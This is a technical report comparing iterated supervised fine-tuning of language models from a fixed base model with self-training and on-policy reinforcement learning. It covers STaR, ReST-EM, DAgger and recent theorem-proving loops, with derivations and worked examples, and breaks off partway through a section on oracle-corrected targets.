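# Iterated supervised fine-tuning from a fixed base model, compared with self-training and on-policy reinforcement learning

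## The training loop and the choices that define it

Iterated supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on text that the model has helped to produce. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that adjusts the weights to make given target outputs more likely for given prompts. People ordinarily write the targets, but in iterated SFT the model generates candidate outputs, a check or an outside authority turns them into targets, and developers fine-tune on the result. The fine-tuned model then generates the candidates for the next round.

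The motive is mostly a shortage of good human data. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) points out that collecting human solutions to complex problems is expensive and requires expert knowledge, while a computer can automatically check a model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems.

In one form of the loop, every pass starts from the same fixed weights, the base model, so only the data carry over from one pass to the next. The base model may be fresh from pretraining on general text, or developers may have already tuned it to follow instructions. This loop superficially resembles self-training and on-policy reinforcement learning. Self-training, in the broad sense, means training a model on its own outputs after the model itself or some check has selected or labelled them. It often continues from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) instead of returning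 to the base model. On-policy reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but only on those it has just produced.

### One round, then a second

A round is one pass of generating outputs, turning them into targets and fine-tuning on them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple loop that starts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with public weights, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person can use to carry a small dog, and the correct answer is a basket. The data set includes the correct answers but not the reasoning that leads to them.

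The prompts for the first round are the 9,741 training questions, each preceded by a few worked examples that show the model how to reason before it answers. For every question, GPT-J writes a short piece of reasoning, which the paper calls a rationale, and then an answer. A program compares the answer with the recorded one. If they match, the rationale and answer together become a training target, although nothing has checked the rationale. If they do not match, the model tries again with the right answer marked in the prompt as a hint. If the second attempt reaches the right answer, it also becomes a target, but the hint is removed from the stored prompt. Zelikman and colleagues then fine-tune GPT-J on both kinds of target, by default for 40 training steps in the first round.

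In the second round, the fine-tuned model answers the questions, and its outputs go through the same check as before. This model may solve questions that GPT-J missed, and it may word its reasoning differently. The outputs that pass the check form a new training set. The next fine-tuning run starts again from the original GPT-J, lasts 20% more steps than the previous run, and produces the model used in round three. Because this new model inherits none of the first fine-tuned model's weights, the first model's training can influence it only through the text that the first model wrote. The loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

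### Two objectives

Fine-tuning in each round minimises the SFT loss, which Singh and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of training pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$ and a target $y$ of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after reading the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Summing the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole target, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training pairs, and the minus sign makes the loss small when the targets are probable. For example, suppose a target has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The whole target has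 probability 0.4, and the loss is about 0.92 (in natural logarithms). If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.21.

Reinforcement learning has a different aim, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]\right].$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inner average is over outputs sampled from the model for a given prompt, and the outer average is over prompts, so $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts here. With a reward of 1 or 0, $J$ is the probability that a sampled answer is right. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains two equally weighted prompts, which the model solves with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, then $J = 0.6$. The model, viewed as a distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs for each prompt,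 is called the policy, and many papers write it as $\pi_\theta$.

The important difference is that the SFT loss uses a fixed set of outputs $y$, while the expected reward $J$ averages over outputs sampled from the policy being trained, so every change to the weights also changes the outputs being averaged. Optimising $J$ directly therefore requires sampling throughout training, and Singh and colleagues cite the computation this takes for large models as a reason to seek an alternative. Iterated fine-tuning is a compromise in which each round minimises the SFT loss on fixed data, with the aim of increasing the expected reward from round to round. Zelikman and colleagues describe their own loop as an approximation to a policy gradient on the expected reward, in which discarding wrong answers has the same effect as giving them zero reward.

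### Starting weights, targets and fresh outputs

These training loops differ in which weights each round starts from, where its targets come from, and how often the model samples new outputs.

A loop that returns to the base model's weights every round, as STaR does, is a base-reset iteration. A round that starts from the previous round's weights has a warm start. Researchers give similar reasons for the two choices. Zelikman and colleagues return to the base model to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues do so in ReST-EM to limit drift from it. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) use warm starts in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, where they train translation models on successively smaller and better subsets of the models' own outputs. Because large models quickly overfit small data sets, Gulcehre and colleagues fine-tune each new policy from the previous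 one at a lower learning rate. Deciding which choice is better would take a comparison of the two, since the reasons given in the papers do not settle it.

The least selective way to choose training targets is to use every output, as Gulcehre and colleagues do in one variant of their experiments. More often, a filter keeps some outputs unchanged and discards the rest. ReST keeps outputs that score above a threshold on a reward model (a separate network trained to predict human preferences), and raises the threshold from one fine-tuning step to the next. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use a stricter filter in their rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They sample up to 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, drop those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and keep one solution for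 each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tune the pretrained model on these solutions together with the human-written ones.

An oracle is any outside program, person or stronger model whose judgement or wording the loop treats as correct. Unlike a filter, it can add material that the model did not write. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the clearest case, an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). For example, a learner steering a car in a racing game gets into situations that a good driver would have avoided. DAgger records those situations with the expert's action in each, adds them to the data from earlier rounds, and trains the next learner on the whole collection. The learner's actions therefore determine which situations enter the data, while the expert provides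 the correct responses. The counterpart for language models is an output that an oracle has corrected or rewritten to a common standard. This report calls it an "oracle-standardised target", which is not an established term. STaR's hinted answers fall between filtered outputs and oracle-standardised targets, since the data set supplies the answer and the model writes the words around it.

Some loops have no outside check and rely on the model's own judgement. Singh and colleagues mention that Huang and others (2022) replaced the correctness check with a majority vote among the model's sampled answers.

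The methods also differ in how they treat data from earlier rounds. STaR builds a new dataset each round, DAgger keeps all earlier data, and ReST mixes the original human data into every dataset so that its policies do not diverge. This choice probably matters more when each round restarts from the base model, because only the training data then carries information from earlier rounds.

Training methods differ in whether they sample new outputs once, once per round, or at every update of the weights. RFT samples once. STaR and ReST-EM sample once per round and take many gradient steps on the result. ReST runs several fine-tuning steps on each batch, since sampling takes a lot of compute. On-policy training uses outputs sampled from the current weights or from weights only a few updates old. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most widely used method in the later sections, is on-policy.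 *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, reports a run with 64 outputs per question and a single update after each sampling step; the update favours outputs that scored above the average for their group. The frequency of sampling can fall anywhere between these extremes. In iterative maximum likelihood, an older method described by Singh and colleagues, each round of filtered fine-tuning covers only a small batch of prompts, and the smaller the batch, the closer the loop comes to on-policy training.

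In principle, a designer can make each of the three choices separately. For example, *DeepSeekMath* includes a hybrid called online RFT, which filters samples as ordinary RFT does but always draws them from the latest weights. One combination makes little sense, however, because a loop that both sampled and returned to the base model at every update would never get more than one update away from the base.

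*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which trains on pairs of outputs to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model, and uses no separate reward model. The original procedure runs once, and iterative DPO repeats it with new pairs from the newest model. Expert iteration comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017). A neural network plays the board game Hex against itself, a slower search program works out a strong move in each position, and a new network learns to predict those moves. The new network then guides the search, so the search, which serves as the oracle, improves along with the network.

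| Method | A round starts from | Targets or training signal | Fresh outputs | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Pretrained model (one round only) | Correct and distinct model solutions, plus human ones | Once | Yuan and colleagues |
| STaR | Base model | Outputs with the right answer, some written with a hint | Once a round | Zelikman and colleagues |
| ReST | Last checkpoint | Outputs above a rising score threshold, with human data mixed in | Once for several fine-tuning steps | Gulcehre and colleagues |
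| ReST-EM | Base model | Outputs that pass a right-or-wrong check | Once a round | Singh and colleagues |
| Expert iteration | Newly initialised network | Moves from a tree search | Once a round | Anthony and colleagues |
| DAgger | Not specified | Expert's action in each situation the learner reaches | Once a round | Ross and colleagues |
| Iterative DPO | Not fixed by the name | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected output | Once a round | Rafailov and colleagues (single pass) |
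| GRPO | Latest weights | Each output's reward relative to its group | Every update, or every few | *DeepSeekMath* |

Two of these entries simplify the papers behind them. Anthony and colleagues state that they reinitialise the network's weights before each retraining, but for one comparison they started all the policy networks from one already trained by imitation. DAgger leaves the choice of starting weights open by design. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the formal guarantees do not require retraining on all past data and can also hold for gradient descent on each new data set, which in practice means a warm start.

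### Lineage and loose names

The idea is older than language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989 onto a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to the estimates. This let them identify conditions under which the rule is certain to raise the average reward, even though it can make large changes to the parameters in one step. DAgger, which came from robotics and imitation learning, contributed the practice of collecting data from the learner's own behaviour. Expert iteration followed in 2017, and Anthony and colleagues note that one version of it becomes DAgger if the expert stops improving. STaR, in 2022, cites expert iteration as an inspiration, but its expert, the recorded answers,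 stays fixed. RFT, ReST and ReST-EM appeared in 2023, and ReST-EM was explicitly derived from expectation-maximisation.

These methods share so much ancestry that authors have come to use "self-training", "expert iteration" and "iterated SFT" loosely, and none of these terms indicates whether a loop resets to the base model. "Self-training" appears in the titles of both ReST, which does not reset, and ReST-EM, which does. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses the term for a loop with a tree search, which is close to expert iteration, and *ReST-RL* (2025) uses "Reinforced Self-Training" for a framework that includes online reinforcement learning. The abbreviation RFT has also come to cover different procedures. Yuan and colleagues fine-tune the pretrained model, whereas the RFT in *DeepSeekMath* continues training the model that produced the samples. In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025),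 RFT uses samples from a teacher such as GPT-4, so the student does not learn from its own outputs.

A method's pseudocode doesn't always show whether it resets to the base model at each iteration. STaR's pseudocode explicitly passes the original model to the training step. ReST-EM's pseudocode specifies only that $\theta$ is optimised, in nearly the same words as ReST's, so implementing it literally would produce a warm-start loop. The instruction to fine-tune the base model every time is in the paper's main text.

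## How a round of filtered fine-tuning works

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation. The derivation explains why fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers should make correct answers more likely. It also implies that, with a right-or-wrong check, later rounds would change nothing after an ideal first round.

### The derivation

For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, let $O$ be a binary variable that equals 1 when the output is a success. Its probability depends on the reward:

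$$p(O=1 \mid x,y) \propto f(r(x,y)),$$

where $f$ can be any function that never decreases and never falls below zero. With a right-or-wrong check, the simplest choice makes $O=1$ exactly when the output passes. The aim is to maximise the log-probability that an output sampled from the model succeeds:

$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(O=1 \mid x,y).$$

Under a right-or-wrong check, this is the logarithm of the model's success rate on the prompt. The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. Expectation-maximisation instead works on a lower bound, which uses a second distribution over outputs, $q(y \mid x)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ turns the sum into an average over $q$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which gives

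$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(O=1 \mid x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = L(\theta, q).$$

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The bound is therefore high when $q$ favours outputs that succeed and stays close to the model's current distribution.

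The E-step keeps the model fixed at its current weights, $\theta^t$, and finds the $q$ that makes the bound as high as possible:

$$q^{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p(O=1 \mid x,y)\; p_{\theta^t}(y \mid x).$$

The target distribution is the model's own distribution, with each output reweighted by its chance of success. Under a right-or-wrong check, wrong outputs get a weight of zero and right ones keep their relative probabilities. Sampling from the model and discarding the failures produces samples from this distribution, so there is no need to write it out explicitly.

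The M-step keeps $q^{t+1}$ fixed and changes the weights to bring the model as close to it as possible:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q^{t+1}(y \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\right].$$

Apart from the sign, this is the SFT loss with the accepted outputs as targets. In practice Singh and colleagues use a reward-weighted version,

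$$\theta^{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^t}(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\right],$$

in which a target counts in proportion to its reward and a wrong answer, with reward 0, drops out. The outputs come from the previous round's weights $\theta^t$, which stay fixed while $\theta$ changes, so all the sampling can happen before training starts. One pass through both steps amounts to RFT.

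Neither step can lower the bound, and the E-step makes the bound equal to the true log-probability, so exact alternation cannot reduce the average log success rate on the training prompts. This guarantee requires the M-step to fit the new targets at least as well as the previous model did. ReST-EM starts each fit from the base model and stops when the reward on validation problems no longer improves, so a round can end with a lower average than the previous one. The guarantee also does not cover problems outside the training set.

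### Sampling and the cap

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, using two sets of automatically checkable problems. MATH has 7,500 training problems in competition mathematics, and the introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every MATH problem and 64 to every APPS problem. The sampling temperature was 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens somewhat less random than sampling from the model's own probabilities. Mathematical solutions passed if they reached the recorded answer, and programs passed if they satisfied all the test cases. The fine-tuning data included at most 10 correct solutions to each problem.

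The cap stops easy problems from dominating training. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions in 32 attempts, while one that it solves 10% of the time yields about three. The cap reduces the easy problem's influence from almost ten times that of the hard one to about three times. Singh and colleagues introduced it to keep the data diverse and to prevent overfitting on easy problems. It also brings training closer to the exact M-step, in which $q$ sums to one for every prompt, so easy and hard problems count equally. The reward-weighted version leaves out that normalisation and therefore favours problems the model already solves.

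### Why filtering twice changes nothing

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has two correct answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability 0.15, B with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer with probability 0.80. The E-step discards the wrong answers and divides the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.20, which raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. If the M-step fits these targets exactly, the success rate rises from 0.20 to 1 in one round.

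In the second round every sampled answer passes the filter, so the targets are again 0.75 and 0.25 and the model does not change. An exact binary filter is therefore idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

Graded rewards behave differently, because every round multiplies the probabilities by the reward again. Writing $p_0$ for the base model's distribution, exact fitting gives after $t$ rounds

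$$p_t(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)^t\, p_0(y \mid x).$$

If $r$ is always 0 or 1, then $r^t = r$ and the formula gives the same answer for every $t \ge 1$. Suppose instead that A has reward 0.5 and B has reward 1, and that the model starts with A at probability 0.60 and B at 0.40. After one round, A has weight 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B has weight 0.40, so A's probability is 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43. After a second round it falls to 0.27, and with more rounds it approaches zero.

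| Invented example | Base model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong check: A | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right-or-wrong check: B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right-or-wrong check: wrong answers | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded reward: A, worth 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Graded reward: B, worth 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

ReST's rising threshold also relies on graded rewards. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 would remove A immediately. Singh and colleagues point out that with binary rewards, every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same outputs, so raising it has no effect.

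Later rounds under a binary check can therefore help only where practice departs from this ideal. One departure is the limited number of attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts have a 48% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and when they all fail, the problem contributes no targets. A later round may solve it by luck, or because training on other problems has made the model better at this one. If that transfer raises the success rate to 10%, the chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts rises to 97%. The derivation leaves out transfer because it treats each prompt separately, but filtered training can improve scores on unseen test problems only through transfer.

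Fitting is also imperfect, so a fine-tuned model still makes mistakes, which the next filter removes. In a base-reset loop, removing them does not by itself improve the next model. Suppose training gets only halfway from the base model to the targets in the first example, so that A rises to 0.45, B to 0.15, and the success rate to 0.60. Filtering this model's outputs gives the same targets, 0.75 and 0.25, so another halfway fit from the base model ends at 0.60 again. The second round can do better only if the first changed the mix of correct answers or supplied more of them, or if the second trains for longer.

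The sampling temperature does change the mix, though not obviously for the better. If A and B were single choices sampled at temperature 0.7, their ratio would rise from 3:1 in the base model to about 4.8:1 after one round and 9.4:1 after two. The filter would accept all of these answers, so the second round would make the model more repetitive but no more accurate.

### What ReST-EM gained from repetition

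Later models have made the absolute scores in the 2023 ReST-EM experiments outdated, but the experiments are still useful. Singh and colleagues compared repeated rounds with sampling more solutions in a single round. For the single round, they collected three times the usual number of solutions per MATH problem from the base version of PaLM 2-L, the largest model they used, and fine-tuned once. This gave a test accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 41% after two rounds of the ordinary loop and 41.9% after three.

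Three ordinary rounds collect about as many samples as the one enlarged round, so the 1.6-point difference in accuracy (41.9% versus 40.3%) comes from sampling from an improved model. The total improvement reported for PaLM 2-L on MATH is 6.34 points, so a single large round would have achieved roughly three-quarters of it. The 1.6-point difference is itself uncertain, because in a separate test of a single round, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training questions rose from 2,000 to 4,000. Singh and colleagues suggest that this drop may reflect variation between fine-tuning runs, but they lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to measure it.

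On APPS, most of the gain came in round one. Further rounds made the models worse on APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with each round while test accuracy did not, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. If the process were simply idempotent, test accuracy would stay flat after round one. The decline suggests that later rounds were still changing the model, but in ways specific to the problems it had already trained on.

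The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also outperformed the base model when each was sampled several times per problem. With a majority vote over 64 solutions, accuracy on MATH rose from 44.02% for the base model to 48.82% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also improved pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct, at every $k$ tested, usually by the most at $k=1$. This pattern would appear if fine-tuning only raised the probability of correct solutions that the base model could already produce. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from 5% to 20% adds 15 points to pass@1 but less than 4 to pass@64, which was already at 96%. The pass@k results therefore show that the model found correct solutions more often, but not whether it learned to solve problems that the base model could not solve.

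Singh and colleagues sorted MATH questions by the base model's success rate and found the largest gains on those of medium difficulty, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This fits how the method works, since easier questions leave little room for improvement and harder ones yield few correct solutions to learn from. A thousand training questions were enough for a substantial gain.

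Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the model on about 5,000 MATH questions, one using a single human solution per question and the other a single correct solution written by the model. The second copy scored higher. They suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *OptProver*, where a theorem-proving model got worse after fine-tuning on proofs formalised from two textbooks. The textbook proofs had an average perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) of 2.9 and 3.2, against 2.6 for proofs from filtered rounds. But removing the textbook samples with perplexity above 5 reduced the decline without eliminating it, and Li and colleagues conclude that low perplexity does not guarantee useful training data.

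### Hints for problems the model cannot solve

STaR reaches the limit on later rounds sooner than ReST-EM. It uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so GPT-J produces one solution per problem, while PaLM 2 produced 32 or 64 in ReST-EM. If GPT-J's one solution is wrong, the problem supplies no target. Zelikman and colleagues observe that improvement stops once the model solves no new training problems.

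This is why the method uses hints. With the correct answer in the prompt, the model samples its reasoning from $p(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{question, answer})$ instead of $p(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{question})$, which should make useful reasoning easier to find. In the earlier example, the hint gives the filter something to accept when the model's success rate without the hint is close to zero.

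Zelikman and colleagues show transfer between problems most clearly with addition. GPT-J had to add two numbers of one to five digits, writing out each column and its carry. Before training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. Learning each length made the next one solvable. With hints, two-digit accuracy reached 32% after one round, and the model learned several lengths at once. Overall accuracy was 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without the written working.

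The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words.

| Result | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy of STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy of STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training problems used without hints | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| Training problems used with hints | 86.7% | 30.3% |

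On CommonsenseQA, STaR with hints came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The final model was trained on solutions to 78.2% of the problems that it had solved without hints and another 8.5% that it had solved with them. The loop without hints solved only 69.7%, so training on the hinted examples seems to have helped the model solve other problems by itself. On GSM8K, hints accounted for only 1.2% of the training problems, and accuracy barely changed.

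Sampling more is another way to look for missing solutions. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 in place of hints, and got worse models than STaR produced without hints. More random sampling often reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and training on that reasoning stopped the models from generalising. ReST-EM, however, worked at a temperature of 0.7 with PaLM 2, and in preliminary experiments Singh and colleagues found that hints produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning. The two groups used very different models and tasks, so their results don't show which remedy is safer in general.

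Hints are also not enough if the starting model is too weak. GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, failed to improve through the loop even on addition. When chance accuracy is high, too many guesses pass the filter, about 20% of them on five-way multiple-choice questions.

### Filtered rounds since 2025

Developers still use filtered rounds, notably in formal theorem proving, where a model writes proofs in a language such as Lean and a compiler checks every step. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran eight rounds that closely follow the base-reset pattern in *Goedel-Prover*. In each round, the current prover attempted every statement in the pool 16 times. The compiler checked the attempts, and the researchers kept one correct proof per statement, chosen at random. To produce the next prover, they fine-tuned the same base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, on all the proofs collected so far.

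Keeping one proof per statement is the strictest form of ReST-EM's cap and gives every solved statement equal weight. The dataset grows only when the prover solves a new statement. By the end, it contained proofs of more than 800,000 statements. Given 32 attempts per problem, the final model solved 57.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of school and competition mathematics in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, solved 50.0%.

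Lin and colleagues report fairly steady gains over the eight rounds, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition. The first round used successful proofs from another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. Lin and colleagues also added problems between rounds, so some of the later gains must come from the new problems and not from better sampling on old ones.

Restarting from the base model each round was practical in their runs because training took much less compute than generating and checking the data. One epoch of training, a single pass through the data, took about 12 hours on four H100 processors, or 48 processor-hours. Generating 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements took six hours on 64 H100s, or 384 processor-hours, and checking the proofs took another ten hours on 8,000 ordinary processors.

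Other developers remove easy material because the model has little left to learn from it. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) begins each round with a deterministic search that follows the model's most confident proof steps. It removes the theorems this search can prove from the pool and keeps their proofs out of the training data. A more random search then attempts the remaining theorems. Rounds that use SFT start from a base model and train on all the data accumulated so far, while rounds with little new data use DPO on the current model. Sampled proofs averaged 10.2 steps in an early round and 16.7 in a later one. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign of growing ability, although removing the easy theorems would by itself raise the average. After ten rounds and a final round of DPO, the system reached 72.95% on miniF2F, a cumulative score that is not comparable with Goedel-Prover's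 score from 32 attempts.

The successor system, BFS-Prover-V2, applies the same idea to single proof steps. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL...*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) discard the steps that the model found most predictable, arguing that they carry no new signal and encourage overfitting. They also discard the most surprising steps, which were often needlessly complicated. Performance still levelled off after several rounds.

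Another response is to increase the supply of solvable problems. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Spark-Prover-X1*, had more than four million formal statements, of which existing provers could solve only about half. They used a language model to break the unsolved ones into smaller goals, which they added to the data for further pretraining. Like STaR's hints, the smaller goals make problems useful for training that would otherwise contribute nothing. In *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use filtered rounds to train models that operate phone applications. They keep adding new demonstrations from people and other models to the filtered outputs, expressly to raise the ceiling on performance.

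Gains from a second round can be hard to detect when data are scarce. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that process input continuously, 221 of 1,320 recorded episodes passed the filter in round one. A second batch of the same size brought the pooled total to only 291. Round two continued training from round one's weights instead of restarting from the base model. Between the rounds' final checkpoints, accuracy on 200 test scenarios fell from 72.0% to 70.0% when the agent worked on streaming input and rose from 63.5% to 68.5% when it took turns. The 95% confidence intervals extend about six points either side, so neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

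Filtered rounds can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements in Lean of what a program must do. A specification passes if it compiles, gives the right verdict on fixed test cases and satisfies several language-model judges. They fine-tuned the models on 19,492 samples, including 4,564 from programming-contest problems that they added through expert iteration, and then applied reinforcement learning on 8,579 further problems. After both stages, the smaller of their two models, with nine billion parameters, solved 82.7% of the test problems within four attempts, up from 0.7%. Reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning alone at both model sizes, so the fine-tuning data, less than a quarter of which came from the filtered rounds, can account for only part of that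 rise.

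## Targets corrected or rewritten by an oracle

A filter supplies no target for a problem the model never solves, and it keeps any odd style in the solutions it accepts. An oracle that changes the text can fix both shortcomings, but the model then trains on wording it might never have produced itself.

### How much of the output survives

Let $O(x, y)$ be the target that the oracle returns after the model answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. The loop's behaviour depends on how much of $y$ the oracle keeps in the target.

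Some oracles ignore $y$, so that $O(x, y) = g(x)$. For example, a stronger model might solve every problem from scratch, in which case training on its solutions is ordinary distillation. Repeating the round with the same prompts produces the same targets, and fine-tuning the same base model on them gives the same result apart from randomness in training. If the stronger model samples its solutions, a new round produces new text, but developers could have collected all of it at the start.

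Other oracles keep the content of $y$ but correct its errors, wording or format, producing an oracle-standardised target. The loop stays partly closed because the next model still learns the current model's choice of method, though not its style.

A filter either returns $y$ unchanged or returns nothing. *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) uses "oracle" only in this narrow sense, for a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

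An invented example shows the difference. The prompt asks how many pencils there are in 15 boxes of 12, and the model writes "okie! 15 tens is 150, 15 twos is 20, so 170 pencils!!" The second product is wrong and should be 30.

| What the oracle does | Target for this output | Target if the model had not slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the output | 12 × 15 = 12 × 5 × 3 = 60 × 3 = 180. Answer: 180. | The same |
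| Corrects and rewrites it | 15 × 10 = 150. 15 × 2 = 30. 150 + 30 = 180. Answer: 180. | The same |
| Accepts or rejects it | None | okie! 15 tens is 150, 15 twos is 30, so 180 pencils!! |

The corrected target keeps the model's idea of splitting 12 into ten and two. The filter discards that idea when the model makes a mistake, and otherwise keeps the "okie" as well.

Correction also changes how often each solution method appears in the data. In the earlier filtering example, the model gave correct answer A with probability 0.15, correct answer B with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer with probability 0.80. Suppose that A and B are two methods of solution, and that the wrong answers are failed attempts at A (0.20) and at B (0.60). Filtering produces targets that use A 75% of the time, because the model carries out A more reliably. Correcting every attempt while keeping its method produces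 targets that use A only 35% of the time, because the model tries B more often. Since corrected data include each method as often as the model attempts it, correction could teach mostly a method that the model is bad at carrying out.

A perfect corrector, like a binary filter, changes nothing the second time it is applied. It leaves less for later rounds to do than a filter does, because it can supply a target for every prompt in round one, including prompts for which a filter would need a later round or one of STaR's hints.

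### What standardising gains and costs

When an oracle rewrites targets in a standard format, fewer accidental features carry over from one round to the next. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps the greetings, length and layout of every response it accepts. A rewriting oracle replaces these with its own choices, although some traits of the original writer may survive. Using a single format also means that the model has to learn only one, and that the next round's checker can find the answer in the expected place.

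Correcting a bad reply also keeps its prompt in the training set, paired with an acceptable answer, whereas a filter would remove the prompt. Meng and colleagues describe how filtering can fail for toxic language. If developers delete toxic examples from a fine-tuning set, the model never trains on toxic prompts and may still reply offensively to them. Filtering can also remove much of the data, and it makes no use of the bad examples.

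The most direct drawback of rewriting is that it makes the targets less likely under the base model. If the base model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.8, the loss on the whole solution is about 22. If rewriting lowers the typical probability to 0.5, the loss is about 69. Training then has to change the model more, and part of that change only teaches it wording unrelated to solving the problem. This may be why training on human solutions helped PaLM 2 less than training on its own.

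The oracle's quality also limits the quality of the targets, because an oracle that cannot solve a problem cannot reliably correct a solution to it. It limits the trained model less, because a model can become more accurate than the flawed targets it was trained on, as experiments later in this section illustrate.

The oracle's biases recur in every round, even when training restarts from the base model, because they are in the data. Suppose an oracle introduces errors into 5% of the correct solutions it rewrites. If it always damages the same solutions, 5% of the targets are faulty in every round. If it damages solutions at random and cannot detect the errors later, they accumulate. With exact fitting, each new model reproduces the existing errors and the oracle adds more, so about 10% of the targets are faulty after two rounds and 23% after five.

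### When the learner chooses the situations

Repeating distillation doesn't help because its prompts stay fixed. Repetition is essential in DAgger, even though its expert also chooses an action regardless of what the learner did, because each new learner reaches new situations.

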